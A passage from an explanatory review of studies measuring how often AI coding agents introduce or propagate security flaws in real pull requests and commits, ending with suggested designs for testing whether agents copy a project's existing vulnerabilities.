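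*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a scan of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The scan found a suspicious security pattern in 2.9% of the requests submitted by AI agents, a lower share than in those submitted by people. The rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code. People may use the two tools for different tasks or projects, so this gap doesn't show that Claude Code would write less secure code for the same task. Many pull requests change code that has nothing to do with security, which helps explain why these rates are so far below those in benchmarks.

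Counting flaws before and after a change can also miss new flaws that are offset by fixes. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that received no discussion, and found that 98.53% of them did not change the project's total number of vulnerabilities. A request that fixed one flaw and copied another would fall into that group. For most of the agents, the types of flaw they introduced most often were also the ones they fixed most often.

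One finding suggests that many flaws come more from the model than from the project. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to pick out AI-written code in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects. This could happen if the projects used the same model and it wrote the same code regardless of context. But the projects could also have had similar code to begin with, and ruling that out would require checking what context each model was given.

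The other finding, from *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), is that models and agents fixing reported bugs in open-source Python projects sometimes abandoned safe code that the project already had. When asked to improve password storage, Llama 3.3 wrote a new, weaker method instead of upgrading the project's existing one, which used the strong algorithm Argon2. An agent called OpenHands bypassed the standard database tools of the web framework Django and built an SQL query partly by joining strings. Both could have written safer code by following the project's existing code more closely.

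That study also comes closest to testing whether a project's condition matters. The researchers found no significant relationship between the number of new flaws in a project and its size, complexity or ease of maintenance. But they studied only a few dozen projects, and they compared total flaws, which also depend on how many bugs the models had to fix in each project. They did not test whether a project's existing security flaws made a difference.

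No published study of real commits appears to have tested whether agents spread existing flaws. The ETH Zurich researchers describe *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, which was an experiment, as the first empirical study of the question. The data for a commit study may already exist. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), researchers collected AI-written commits from more than 6,000 repositories and scanned the code immediately before and after each one. They used the scans to find new problems and track how long those problems lasted, but the scans from before each commit could also show which flaws were already there.

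A simple correlation in such data would be misleading. A project with many SQL injection flaws usually has many database queries, so a new change to it is more likely to contain a query and thus the flaw. Researchers should instead compare projects with different histories by the share of their new queries that are unsafe. Even then, a team that tolerated unsafe queries in the past may also review new ones less strictly. Comparing AI-written changes in the same project shortly before and after someone fixed its old queries would remove some of that difference, though the team may also have started asking its assistant for safer code around the same time.
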